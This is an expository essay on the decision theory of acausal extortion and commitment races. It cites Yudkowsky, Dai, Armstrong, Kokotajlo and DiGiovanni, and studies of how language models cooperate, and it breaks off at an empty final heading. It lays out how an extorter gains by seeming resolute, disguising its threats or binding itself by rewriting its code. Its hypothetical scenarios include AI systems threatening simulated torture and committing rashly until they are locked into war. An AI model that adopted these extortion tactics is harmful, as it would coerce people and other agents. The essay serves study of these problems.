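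A target of acausal extortion has never met the extorter, so it has little other evidence to use. Its p must also account for the possibility that no extorter exists. If the target thinks there is a 10% chance that the extorter exists, and a 20% chance that it is resolute if it does, then p is only 0.02. The target should refuse when the threatened harm is 10 times the loss from complying, but comply when the harm is more than 50 times that loss.

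### The gain from becoming resolute

An agent that pays resolute extorters but refuses responsive ones gives the responsive ones a reason to become resolute. A responsive extorter gets nothing from this agent. If it instead commits to punishing every refusal, and the agent knows this, the agent will pay, because paying means a loss of 1 and refusing means a loss of 10.

*Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that credits its model to Yudkowsky, shows how much this can be worth. A baron and a countess play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The baron chooses a tactic, which is a response to each of the countess's possible moves, and he can foresee how she will react to it. She treats his tactic as fixed. His best tactic is to copy her move, which leads her to cooperate, and they get 3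 each.

The post then gives each of them a nuclear bomb that would ruin both. The baron's best tactic is now to defect if the countess cooperates and set off his bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates and gets 0, he gets 5, and the bomb never goes off. Treating the baron's tactic as fixed got her 3 in the first game, but here it leaves her worse off than if both had defected.

A single extorter benefits from the change only if the target learns of it. A driver who secretly resolves never to swerve does not alter the agent's prior, so if the agent's policy is to drive on, this driver crashes. An extorter gains by showing the target its code or by belonging to a population in which p is already above the threshold. It can also gain by appearing resolute when it is not, because a target that gives in never finds out whether the extorter would have carried out the threat.

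Acausal extorters cannot show the target anything, so an extorter's success depends on whether the target models it as resolute, whether or not it actually is. A person who sets out to imagine the most frightening extorter will naturally imagine a resolute one, but this is not evidence that any real extorter is resolute.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates the target's dilemma with HawkBot, a program that never swerves in the game of Chicken. A driver who swerves for HawkBot gives other drivers a reason to become HawkBot. But a driver who never swerves, even for HawkBot, is in effect another HawkBot, and the two crash. The commenter concludes that neither policy can be right.

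*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky arguing that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock would, unless somebody is willing to give something up to punish its way of deciding. An agent benefits from being able to respond to good offers, but he sees no benefit in being able to respond to threats, and thinks an agent should be more like a rock in this respect. In his example, a prisoner's dilemma with bombs, nobody would threaten to set off a bomb against a rock that can only defect, because the threat could not change what the rock does.

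The post responds that an extorter might well destroy an occasional rock, since this could convince its other victims that surrender is their best option and would remove any advantage in turning oneself into a rock. The extorter would then itself be a kind of rock, one that always attacks, and Yudkowsky's advice does not cover this case.

An extorter can lose a lot with this strategy. In the post, each player loses 100 if a bomb goes off. With the other payoffs taken from the baron's game, the extorter gets 5 from a victim who surrenders, −100 when it sets off the bomb, and 1 if it makes no threat and both players defect. If a fraction x of its victims surrender, threatening is worthwhile only when 5x − 100(1 − x) is more than 1, so more than 96% of them have to surrender. The strategy is much more attractive when the extorter loses little by punishing. Alice, for example, needs only a little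 over a third of her victims to pay. An acausal extorter has the further problem that its victims never hear about one another's punishment, so they would have to work out for themselves that the extorter destroys rocks.

Becoming resolute also exposes an extorter to others who have done the same. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm among advanced AI systems, because fewer agents will accept an aggressive demand than a fair one. But DiGiovanni points out that an agent with extreme preferences, or one very confident that others will back down, may consider the risk worth taking. Possible minds vary a great deal, so a target cannot assume that p is negligible just because resolute threats are dangerous for most agents that make them.

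### Obstacles that nobody put there

The defenders' main answer is that an agent should yield to an obstacle that happens to be fixed, but not to one that somebody fixed in order to influence the agent. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) explains this with an experiment in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the proposer faces a robot whose code rejects any offer that would give it less than $9. If the robot were a natural part of the environment, the proposer should offer $9 and keep $1, just as a farmer should accept a poor harvest rather than reject it as unfair. But if someone designed the robot, the proposer should not reliably give it $9. Otherwise, any opponent able to rewrite itself could become such a robot and collect $9.

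The refusal is aimed at whoever decided to build the robot. One participant in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 discussion, says that refusing "punishes the prior decision to be unfair", even if only a literal rock is left to receive the refusal. Similarly, in mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer could not stop her program once it was running, but her decision to run it depended on her prediction. If an extorter makes itself resolute because it expects targets to yield, its last free decision depended on that expectation, so a policy of refusing could have influenced it.

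People seem to treat fixed and chosen offers differently. In the experiments Yudkowsky reviews, people often reject an offer of $2 out of $10, but are far more likely to accept it if they know the rules barred the proposer from offering more. If they simply disliked unequal splits, the rule should have made no difference. The participants knew about the rule, though, so they did not have to guess why the offer was so low.

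*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game in which two players each name a sum and receive it only if the total is no more than $10. LDT, or logical decision theory, is a collective name for TDT, UDT, FDT and their relatives. Against a rock with "$9" painted on it, an LDT agent names $1 because it cannot do better, which leaves $9 for the rock. The agent accepts $1 only if the rock is natural. If a player builds a machine that always names $9, or turns itself into one, the agent refuses to settle for $1 and both get nothing.

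The post then argues that no agent does best in every problem. An agent that always names $1 against the rock averages at most $5 against a copy of itself, because the two are in identical positions, but the rock would have got $9 from that same opponent. An agent that sometimes asks the rock for more than $1 averages less than $1 against it, whereas another rock with "$1" painted on it would have got $1 every time.

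Several readers were unpersuaded. One objected that the first comparison is unfair, because the copy gives way to a natural rock but not to an agent that names the same sum. Another said that doing better in one case does not make an agent more rational, or else buying a winning lottery ticket would be rational too. These are reasonable objections to the post's claim about rationality, but a target of extortion still faces the trade-off. If it yields to fixed opponents, it loses something whenever it meets one, and if it refuses, it loses much more when the opponent really could not have done otherwise.

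### Telling the two apart

Examining an obstacle may not reveal whether somebody made it fixed for strategic reasons, since a natural rock and an artificial one can be identical. The target has to ask whether the obstacle would exist if nobody had ever been expected to yield to it. A boulder rolling down a hill passes this test, so a driver should swerve. A lender who repossesses the house of someone who stops paying also passes, as long as the lender wants its money back and would repossess even if the warning had never influenced anyone. A machine that harms people for refusing to pay its owner probably fails, because it is hard to explain except as an attempt to make them pay.

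A vengeful temperament is harder to classify. Nobody chooses it, so it seems fixed, but natural selection may have favored it because others gave way to vengeful individuals. Macé and colleagues mention a similar case in which evolution has given the predictor a preference for crashing. A target's refusal today cannot causally change that history. An FDT agent would have to decide whether its choice is linked to those of the earlier victims whose surrender made vengefulness advantageous, and nobody has a general method for establishing such links.

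A citizen who applied this test and refused to yield to anything designed to influence them would also have to ignore parking fines, because governments set penalties largely to influence behavior. A defender can reply that a fair penalty is not extortion, because people are better off with such rules than without them. That may be right, but it relies on a comparison with some default, and the definition of extortion is vague about what the default is. A target therefore needs to know more than why an obstacle exists to decide whether to yield.

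Extorters can also hide their origins. In the 2025 discussion, the participant who defended refusal argued that this tactic would stop working if it became common, because once most of the rocks people meet are disguised extorters, people will suspect every rock and refuse them all.

Whether an agent that cannot tell natural obstacles from the others should refuse them all depends on what share are natural. Suppose an agent that always yields would meet 100 fixed obstacles, of which 5 are natural and 95 exist only because their makers predicted that it would yield. If the agent loses c = 1 by yielding to an obstacle and d = 10 by refusing, it loses 100 by yielding to them all. If its policy is to refuse them all, nobody makes the 95, and it loses 50 to the 5 natural ones. If 20 of the 100 were natural, it would lose 200 by refusing and still lose 100 by yielding. With these values, the agent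 should refuse them all only if fewer than one in ten are natural.

This is the same threshold as in Chicken, but the probability it applies to, p, is smaller. It now includes only extorters who would have been resolute whatever they predicted, and excludes those who became resolute because they predicted that the target would yield.

Even a crude test of an obstacle's origin can help a lot. Suppose the agent yields only to obstacles that seem natural, and its test recognizes nine out of ten natural obstacles and is fooled by one disguise in ten. An extorter with Alice's gains and losses benefits from a disguise only if it works more than a third of the time, so no such extorter would use one. Out of 5 natural obstacles, the agent yields to 4.5 on average and wrongly refuses 0.5, for a total loss of 9.5 instead of 50. The test gives much less protection against extorters who lose almost nothing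 by punishing, because they gain even if their disguise rarely works.

The original poster found another difficulty, which concerns making an exception for extorters who became resolute before they had any idea that the agent would make it. Yielding to them seems to do the agent little harm and attract no additional threats, because they were not responding to its policy. But if many agents make the exception, becoming resolute without looking at one's targets is a winning strategy for anyone who happens to adopt it. The poster, who had confidently proposed a solution, now called this a possibly fatal flaw. A tentative reply was that even a simple extorter might be able to imagine the simple parts that make up a more complex agent's reasoning, and so might be deterred. This would narrow the exception, but only for extorters who think about how their targets will respond.

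When no threat has been sent, the target can learn about the extorter's origins only by reasoning about why such an extorter would exist. If the most plausible answer is that targets like itself would comply, the extorter is a strategic obstacle, and by the defenders' argument the target should refuse. The target has good reason to comply only if it believes in an extorter that harms those who refuse, spares those who comply, and would do both even if the extorter expected nobody to comply. A being that simply enjoys causing harm does not qualify, because complying would not stop it, but a fanatic who considers refusal a sin or a badly designed machine that follows a fixed rule could. The distinction between fixed and strategic obstacles is therefore more helpful against unsent threats than against received ones, but a large enough harm could still make it worth complying with the few extorters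 that remain.

### Refusing part of the time

The target can also choose at random, refusing just often enough to make threats unprofitable. Yudkowsky informally suggests a rule of this kind for the game of splitting $10, under which an unfair demand brings the other player no more on average than a fair one would. An extorter's fair share is nothing, so Bob should make sure that Alice gains nothing on average by threatening him. With $1,000 to gain and $500 to lose, she breaks even when he pays a third of the time. If he pays slightly less often, a responsive Alice has no reason to threaten him, and if she does so anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. Bob has to know roughly what Alice stands to gain and lose, and if punishing him cost her almost nothing, he would have to refuse almost every time. *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that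 nobody has derived such a rule from a formal decision theory. The rule also gives Bob little protection from a resolute Alice, who costs him about $7,000 on average when he could have paid $1,000. DiGiovanni asks why an agent should be confident that the other side will adapt to a policy like this one, when the agent chose it in order not to adapt to them.

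## Which agent adapts to the other's choice

When players move in turn, the later player adapts to the earlier one. If one driver in a game of Chicken visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Acausal extortion has no such order, because neither the target nor the extorter sees the other's move. They reason about each other, possibly centuries apart, and each has to assume something about how the other will respond. The agent whose policy the other treats as fixed usually gets the better deal.

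### A regress with no first move

Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that TDT could not settle which agent should adapt to the other's choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about problems he had not solved, he explained that the theory works only when the other agent's decision is a function of the TDT agent's choice alone. In Newcomb's problem, the rules provide this function by stating how the predictor responds. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical reasoners, symmetry provides it, because both make the same choice.

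The theory runs into trouble when each agent's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own. A careful player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if its partner would match its choice. If the partner would cooperate regardless, the player would rather defect. The partner applies the same test, so each player's condition refers to the other's in an endless regress. Two players in identical positions can end this regress by expecting to reach the same conclusion, but an extorter and its target can't, because one is deciding whether to threaten and the other whether to pay.

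### The "stupid winner" problem

In August 2009, Wei Dai described a game to Yudkowsky in which this gap lets a simpler agent beat a subtler one. Omega has built two AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. A designer submits a third AI. Omega shows the third AI's source code to the two TDT AIs, then picks two of the three at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which AI it is facing. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

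Suppose the designer submits a CDT agent, which will defect. Each TDT AI then has an even chance of facing the CDT agent or the other TDT AI, which will make the same choice it does. If it cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT AI and 0 against the CDT agent, for an average of 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 against either opponent. The TDT AIs therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever it plays one of them. A third TDT AI would have cooperated and got 5, so the designer does better by submitting the CDT agent. With these payoffs, the TDT AIs would cooperate as long as the chance of facing a CDT agent was below 80%.

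Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners". The CDT agent never considers that its choice might be linked to another player's, and it benefits because the TDT AIs understand this and choose their best response. Dai argued that a TDT agent playing in the designer's place would rewrite itself to defect if the stakes were high enough. That would undermine one of TDT's main selling points, that an agent following it should never wish it followed another theory.

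Yudkowsky first replied that the game falls outside the class of problems TDT was meant for, since Omega's AIs respond to how the submitted AI makes its decision as well as to what it decides. He also questioned whether Omega's AIs would have to tolerate the CDT agent. They could resolve to defect whenever the designer submits one, which would give the designer a reason to submit a TDT agent instead.

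He compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" for "defect" written on it. The cardboard can profit when other players make allowances for it, but that does not make it rational, and it will do badly wherever a different response is needed. If a designer wrote the "D" because they expected the TDT AIs to tolerate it, the designer has already adapted to the AIs, so it is doubtful that the AIs must treat the cardboard's choice as coming first. The later advice to yield to natural rocks but not to manufactured ones rests on the same idea.

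Dai was not persuaded, arguing that a player who becomes a CDT agent can't be distinguished from agents that were always CDT agents, and so gets the same treatment. Another participant answered that if many players did this, genuine CDT agents would look suspicious too, so only a limited number of agents could profit from appearing to have moved first. Yudkowsky conceded that the real problem was that his theory was incomplete about logical order, meaning which decision counts as first when the order in time is irrelevant.

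### Does the weaker predictor move first?

Dai suggested that logical order might follow from the ability to simulate. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B counts as moving first. B can treat A's decision as depending on B's own, while A has to take B's decision as given once it has worked out what B will do.

This would make A's greater ability a handicap in Chicken, because the weaker driver refuses to swerve and the stronger one foresees the refusal and gives way. Dai took such a result as a sign that something was wrong with the theory, since an agent can always leave some of its computing power unused and so should never regret having it. But leaving it unused may not help a TDT agent. Its opponents might reason in the same way and also compute less, or might not believe that it had left the power unused.

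Moving second is sometimes an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can work out the other's move wins, and a general benefits from knowing the enemy's plan while concealing their own. Extortion is more like Chicken, because each side wants the other to see it as committed, the extorter to its threat and the target to its refusal.

Yudkowsky thought that because both agents want to move first, probably neither does, and no fixed order of decisions will resolve the problem. He also thought computing power was a distraction, since simple problems need very little of it. In his view, an agent can choose what to respond to. It should respond to offers it wants others to make and ignore most threats, even if this means dying with an opponent who has resolved to destroy the universe unless the agent pays a ransom. He called his understanding of these matters shaky and said he would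 not try such things in real life.

Dai also found that too much calculation can prevent cooperation that both players want. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move before making its own. An agent that updates on that move loses the link between its choice and the first player's, because it is no longer uncertain about what the first player did. A UDT agent does not update on observations, so it keeps the link. But if the second player has enough computing power, it can calculate the move by simulating the first player, which also removes the uncertainty, and it then defects. The first player expects this and defects too. With the payoffs from Dai's other game, each gets 1 instead of 5.

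A participant objected that the first player's move might depend on the second's, in which case no simulation would return a simple answer. Dai replied that a stronger player can keep simulating until the weaker one runs out of time and has to move. In Dai's formulation of UDT, the agent cannot choose whether to run the simulation, because the part of it that reasons about mathematics determines this, and the theory treats that part as a black box.

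### The demand game

The disadvantage of adapting is clearest in the demand game, which generalizes cousin_it's example of a human bargaining with a superintelligence. Each player names a number from 0 to 10, and both get nothing if the total exceeds 10.

The best reply to any number x is 10 − x. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is therefore stable, because neither player could gain by changing only its own number. Both 5 and 5 and 9 and 1 are stable, and the rules don't favor either pair.

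A player known to predict perfectly and always make the best reply is in the superintelligence's position, so its opponent names 9 and it settles for 1. If it had been known to be unable to predict, the two might well have named 5 each, which would have given it 4 more.

The predictor is at a disadvantage because it makes the best reply to whatever demand it foresees. It could instead name 10 − x when it foresees a demand x of 5 or less, and name 10 when it foresees anything higher. An opponent who asked for 9 would then get nothing, and would do best by naming 5.

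This works only if the opponent takes the predictor's policy into account, in which case the opponent is the one adapting. Suppose the opponent thinks the predictor will give way with probability w and otherwise stand firm. Naming 5 gets the opponent 5 for certain, and naming 9 gets it 9w on average. So it names 9 when w is more than 5/9, and a predictor that stands firm gets nothing when it could have had 1 by giving way.

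### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* applies the same idea to blackmail, using the model behind the example of the baron and countess with nuclear bombs. In this version, the countess has had an affair with the baron. She can pay him or not, and he can reveal the affair or stay silent. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 10. If he reveals the affair, they each lose 100. Her losses are ten times those in the running example.

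The countess has two options, and the baron again chooses a tactic that specifies what he will do in each case. He evaluates a tactic by assuming that she already knows he is using it and working out her best reply. This avoids the regress of modeling her model of him.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
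| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic, and the countess pays. He never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter to him how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. He could add burning down his own palace to the threat, as long as he could still bind himself to do it.

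Armstrong lists four conditions for the blackmail to work. The first two are that the countess cannot react to what the baron does and that he can react to what she does, both of which require him to act after her. He must also be able to bind himself to a tactic in advance, and she must find it plausible that he has done so.

Armstrong restates these conditions without reference to time for two rational agents that exchange source code. The countess chooses between paying and not paying, while the baron chooses among tactics that depend on her choice. He correctly models her as treating his decision as a fact she cannot influence. Armstrong says that the baron then has a "superior epistemic vantage", a term he takes from Yudkowsky.

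In the programs Armstrong sketches, the baron and the countess both correctly work out what the other will do, so the baron doesn't win by knowing more. His program tries each of the four tactics on the countess's program and picks the one with the best result. Her program runs his until it finds his tactic, accepts that tactic as given and picks the best reply. The baron wins because only his program chooses a tactic by checking how the other will adapt to it. Armstrong built this difference into the programs, so the model shows what follows from the baron's position but not why a well-designed countess would accept hers.

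If the two swapped positions, the countess would lose nothing. She would consider the policy of never paying and see that the baron's best reply was to stay silent. Armstrong gives a similar case in which the baron adapts to the choice of her brother, an archduke. The archduke threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails the countess. The baron takes this threat as given and leaves her alone.

The two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other. Each would have to be right that the other treated its tactic as fixed, even though the other was varying its own tactic in response. Armstrong admits that his informal version of this argument skips over difficulties, and that his two programs might run forever against other opponents.

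A target can't escape extortion by refusing to treat anyone's rule as fixed, because that policy fails in Newcomb's problem. Omega has the superior vantage there, since its rule for filling the boxes depends on the agent's choice and the agent has to accept the rule. An agent that took both boxes in protest would lose the million. It would need to accept Omega's rule and reject the baron's, as Yudkowsky's advice about offers and threats recommends, but following that advice requires a way to tell offers from threats. The programs have no way to do this and handle conditional rewards and conditional punishments identically.

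### Commitments to ignore commitments

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* soon asked why the countess couldn't have committed beforehand to never responding to blackmail. One replied that whoever commits first wins. If the baron has already committed to carrying out his threat, her later commitment won't stop him. If she had committed first and he knew about it, he would never have made the threat.

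Another reader denied that "first" means anything here, because an agent's source code already determines what the agent will do in every situation, including ones it has never considered. The agent can discover this fact about itself or tell somebody about it at a particular time, but the fact itself isn't tied to any time. A third reader concluded that the countess should refuse whenever she wishes she had bound herself to refuse, and that a baron who reads her code will find this rule and leave her alone.

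This is FDT's case for refusal, but the baron can follow the same rule, which is hard to see in its defenders' examples of letters and viruses. Whenever he wishes he had bound himself to carry out a threat, he can carry it out. Armstrong has the baron threaten to tell if the countess doesn't pay *or* tries to stop him from blackmailing her. She can declare that she will never pay a man who says such things, and he can bind himself to ignore that declaration. Each can add another clause to answer the other's latest one, and if neither acts first in time, this exchange has no end.

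A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that no abstract rule about commitments can favor either the target or the extorter. Suppose somebody proved, purely from the structure of commitments, that a target can always protect itself by committing to refuse. The proof wouldn't depend on which agent is the target, so anyone could swap the two roles and prove that an extorter can always succeed by committing to threaten, which contradicts the first result.

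The argument is sound within its limits, but actual threats have payoffs as well as labels, and the payoffs can favor one side. If Alice and Bob both refuse to give way, Alice loses $500 trying to gain $1,000, while Bob loses $10,000 trying to avoid paying $1,000. A rule based on what each stands to lose could therefore treat them differently without contradiction, and here it would probably favor Alice. The baron and the countess are much more evenly matched, since he risks 100 to gain 10 and she risks an extra 90 to save 10.

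The participant also guessed at what two superintelligences would do once they understood all this. They would not simulate each other forever, because that would waste resources and each would know that the other was reasoning in much the same way. If each could extort the other, they might agree to trade instead. If only one could, they might compromise, with the stronger making half the threats it could and the weaker always giving in. In the running example, the target would then lose 0.5 per opportunity on average. The participant disliked this conclusion, had little confidence in it and did not derive it from any decision theory.

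### When neither agent looks

DiGiovanni criticizes graded refusal because an agent that declines to adapt cannot count on its counterpart to adapt instead. This criticism applies to any policy whose value depends on how others react to it. The counterpart may expect many agents to comply with a demand if it is unconditional, and so may also avoid looking at the first agent's policy.

Defenders can reply that capable agents will converge on the same way of bargaining, so an agent that chooses a fair policy can expect others to choose it too. DiGiovanni doubts this too, because two agents can accept the same decision theory but differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and how they approximate calculations too long to do in full. Capable agents might converge on the best method of proving theorems, but there may be no single best method of bargaining, because how well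 a method works depends on who else is bargaining. Agents that developed among different opponents could therefore have learned different methods, and such differences weaken the logical link between their decisions.

Updatelessness does not solve the problem either. It prevents some foolish commitments, since an updateless agent can adopt a policy that takes account of what it learns later. But that policy will not condition on information that would weaken the agent's bargaining position, such as the other side's demand. If two updateless agents both decline to condition on each other's demands, they are back in simultaneous Chicken, where each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

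The demand game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each player expects the other to name either 1 or 9, and assigns probability s to the other naming 1. Naming 9 gets 9s on average and naming 1 gets 1 for certain, so naming 9 is better when s is more than 1/9. If both players think there is a 20% chance that the other will name 1, both name 9, expecting 1.8 on average, and both get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and each would have named 1 if its prior had made the other seem sufficiently unlikely to do so, but nothing guarantees that the two priors lead to compatible demands.

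DiGiovanni considers a procedure that Yudkowsky proposed to soften such clashes. Each agent starts by proposing the outcome it considers fair. If the other disagrees, it offers alternatives that are increasingly bad for itself and slightly worse for the other. Starting from 100 each, for example, it might offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two should eventually agree on an outcome worse than a perfect agreement but better than conflict, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

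An agent might still refuse to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy, which is very confident that its rival, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a disastrous fight and may ask for more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more if Clippy joins. But to verify the promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

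Simultaneous choice is even worse for a target of extortion than for a driver in Chicken. A driver who doesn't swerve gains whenever the other driver happens to swerve, but a target gains nothing from being willing to refuse when the extorter happens not to threaten, because it would have kept its money anyway. Being willing to refuse benefits the target only by deterring threats that the extorter would have made if the target had been willing to pay.

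In the running example, let t be the probability that the target faces a threat if its policy is to pay, and u the probability if its policy is to refuse. Paying loses t on average and refusing loses 10u, so refusing is better only when u is less than a tenth of t. If the extorter doesn't look at the target's policy, and its decision has no other link to the target's, u and t are equal. With both at 0.3, the target loses an average of 0.3 by paying and 3 by refusing.

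An extorter that ignores its target's policy is also gambling. With the baron's payoffs, an unconditional threat gains 10 if the countess pays and loses 100 if she refuses, so he should make it only if he is more than 10/11 sure that she will pay. Alice needs to be only a little over one-third sure. An extorter that loses little by punishing can therefore ignore its target's policy without risking much, and that is when the target has the least reason to expect that refusing will make any difference.

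### Whether language models can predict one another

All of this assumes that the agents can predict each other to some extent. Researchers have begun to examine whether language models can do so when they cannot communicate. Tim Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), a research note from the MATS training program for AI safety researchers, concerns interactions in which agents influence each other without causal contact and have partly conflicting interests.

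In a comment on related work, Chan distinguishes a model's willingness to cooperate at a distance from its ability to do so. Some recent models reason about acausal decision theories when they play games. They also reason superrationally, expecting others to think as they do and choosing what would be best if everyone chose it. This seems to help them avoid defecting against exact copies of themselves. But a model that expects different models to think as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan sees some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. The model that thinks about correlation would then lose to one that doesn't, as in Dai's game.

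Models seem to respond to correlation when they believe it exists. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. The models' apparent preference for cooperating with themselves depended on whether they inferred that the other player's policy was correlated with their own. They cooperated just as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. This is roughly how an FDT or EDT agent would behave, although the experiments do not show that the models would infer the right correlations without help.

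Cuhel and colleagues also found substantial differences between the models, so one model's choices may be a poor guide to another's. An acausal extorter would have no record of its target's behavior that it could use to correct a wrong guess.

A model could try to predict another by asking what it would do itself. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games and found that they behaved alike when competing, but that how far they cooperated varied between developers and between generations of models. Projecting from its own behavior might therefore serve a model well against a pure competitor but mislead it about whether an unfamiliar model will cooperate.

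*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason at length before answering, so they may be easy to predict in that respect. But an opponent who can predict that a model will defect in a prisoner's dilemma still does not know whether it would pay an extorter. A CDT agent, for example, also defects, but it pays when it receives a credible threat and ignores threats that nobody sends. An extorter would need to know how the model responds to threats specifically, and the model would need to know whether the extorter had found this out.

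## Commitments made before the facts are known

Since each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed, both have a reason to settle their policies early. The earlier an agent commits, the less it knows about whom it will face. It may bind itself to refuse extorters who turn out to be more resolute than it expected, or to keep paying long after it learns that nobody would have harmed it.

### Racing to commit

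In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) uses "consequentialists" for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He considers them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and would not retaliate, and they give in to credible threats, even those made deliberately to exploit them. Concern for reputation often restrains them. For example, a child who expects more bullying tomorrow may refuse to hand over lunch money today. But when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, an agent that commits first can largely control what a later one does.

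"First" again refers to the order of reasoning, not clock time. An agent commits first if it does so before its own reasoning leads it to the other side's commitment.

Going updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. A CDT agent can bind itself just to refuse blackmail, but an agent that becomes updateless settles how it will respond to everything it might observe, using the beliefs it holds at that moment. This gives it the advantage of having moved first in all these situations, so it has a strong incentive to become updateless soon. But no real agent can foresee everything that follows from what it already knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other agents' programs would do before it fixes its policy. More thought would improve the policy, but it might also reveal that another agent has already made a demand, which the agent would then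 have to take into account. In acausal bargaining, others may be basing their decisions on a model of the agent's thoughts, so it can't bluff them, and Kokotajlo thinks it is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering encounters between UDT agents. A UDT agent does well against agents that update, because they see its policy and adapt to it. When two UDT agents meet, each tries to be the first to work out how the other would respond to every policy it might adopt. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single act, and the race leaves less time for it. The two agents also cannot count on sharing a prior. People's beliefs tend to agree because they have learned from the same world,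 but a UDT agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before learning.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how such a race could end in disaster. Two AI systems think briefly about commitment races, and each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and become locked into all-out war.

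The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the two systems have 10 units of some resource to divide. The first benefits from every unit, and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 units each, because no other split has a product as high as 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6⅔ units and the second 3⅓, two-thirds of the most each could use. If the first system follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they will ask for 11⅔ units between them, and each will see the other as a bully, even though both made their commitments purely to defend themselves.

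Kokotajlo argues that even advanced systems might commit rashly, because the race to commit first rewards them for doing so before they are wise enough to know better. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but an AI system could bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. Kokotajlo also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

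Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into commitment races, because a sensible one would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably cope, but is not confident that the AI systems people build will be that rational.

### Committing before looking

According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, agents do not need to rush to commit. An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and reads its commitment, and before its own deliberations become too long for anyone else to simulate. It can postpone the first deadline indefinitely by not running that simulation.

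The post illustrates the danger of looking too soon with a story set in 2050. People use a friendly superintelligence to simulate alternative histories, and in one they find an AI that wants only paperclips. This AI knows that some civilizations will simulate it. It warns them that it will simulate them in turn, somewhere else in the universe, and torture them if they aren't making paperclips. They check its code, find that it would do this, and give in, eventually agreeing even to human extinction. If, before running the simulation, they had irrevocably committed to conceding nothing, the AI would have had no reason to threaten them.

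The targets in this story bring the threat on themselves by studying the extorter closely. Yudkowsky was trying to prevent the same thing in 2010 when he advised people not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

If everyone commits before looking, however, their commitments may clash. The poster proposes keeping the punishments in proportion. Suppose two agents share a pie, and each commits to taking 51% without seeing the other's commitment. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other gets above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They take 50% each, and the punishments reduce this to 49%, then 48%, then 47.5%, and so on down to 47%, so each loses only 3% of the pie to this small clash. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% at no risk, hoping that the other had asked for only 30%.

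Larger clashes cause much larger losses under the same rule. If both agents demand D percent of the pie, each gets 200 − 3D percent, so each gets 20% when both demand 60%, and nothing when both demand two-thirds. The remedy also works poorly for extortion. If the target has committed to paying nothing and the extorter to demanding 1, their commitments are only 1 apart, but the target loses 10 unless the extorter has also agreed to punish in proportion.

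The poster first put the chance that the solution works at 75%, but soon noticed the problem of extorters who had resolved to stand firm before knowing the facts, and then claimed only that the scheme might keep a small clash from turning into a disaster. Two agents that think hard about what to commit to might also imagine each other accurately by accident, and so influence each other before they have committed to anything. This risk is especially serious for acausal extortion, because a target can hardly choose a good policy toward extorters without thinking about what they would do.

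### Thinking of something new

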